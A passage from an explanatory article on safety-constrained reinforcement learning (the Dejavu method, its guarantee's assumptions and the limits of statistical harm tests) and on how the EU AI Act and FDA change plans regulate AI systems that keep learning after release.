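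Training directly in the "real" setting earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the safety limit. Dejavu stayed within its 10% allowance on every task and earned more than the other two safe methods. One of those also tested candidate policies on records but hardly improved on its first policy. The other trained candidates in simulation with a penalty for uncertainty and deployed them untested. It needed no "real" steps for training, but the researchers had to tune the penalty separately for each task.

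The guarantee requires that the first policy is safe, the records are independent, conditions do not change, nobody uses the test records to train or choose the candidate, and the cap on the weights never takes effect. The last assumption failed in the experiments, where the cap left an average of 80%, 92% and 98% of the total weight in the three tasks. Removing weight can only make a candidate look safer than it is, so the results support the method in practice, but the proof does not strictly cover them.

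"Safe" here means only that the average harm is below a chosen limit. For a taxi fleet, a 10% lifetime chance of exceeding that limit would be far too high, and the harms that matter most are too rare for this kind of test. Even after 1,024 runs without any harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate is about 3 in 1,000. The method suits frequent, measurable harms, such as a warehouse robot dropping packages.

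### Rules for systems that keep learning

Regulators normally expect a product to stay the same after they approve it. Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems that keep learning after release. It requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. For example, a hiring program might learn from the careers of the people it recommended. It would have no data on how the rejected applicants would have done, so what it learned could appear to confirm an early bias.

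Under the Act's original schedule, this duty was to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Driverless cars mostly fall under the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles.

Under Article 43(4) of the Act, a learning system does not need a new assessment for changes that its developer planned and documented at the first one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. In December 2022, Congress gave it the power to approve plans for future changes, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices two years later. A manufacturer's plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks.

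Suppose a program looks for strokes in brain scans. The plan might allow the company to retrain it on images from a new make of scanner and release the new version without another application, provided that it still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. A change outside the plan, such as looking for tumours too, would generally need a new application.

Plans like this suit systems that learn in separate releases. Even a release cycle as short as Cursor's five hours could in principle follow one if the tests ran automatically. These plans are harder to apply to an agent that changes its own behaviour after every task, because it never has a finished version to test.
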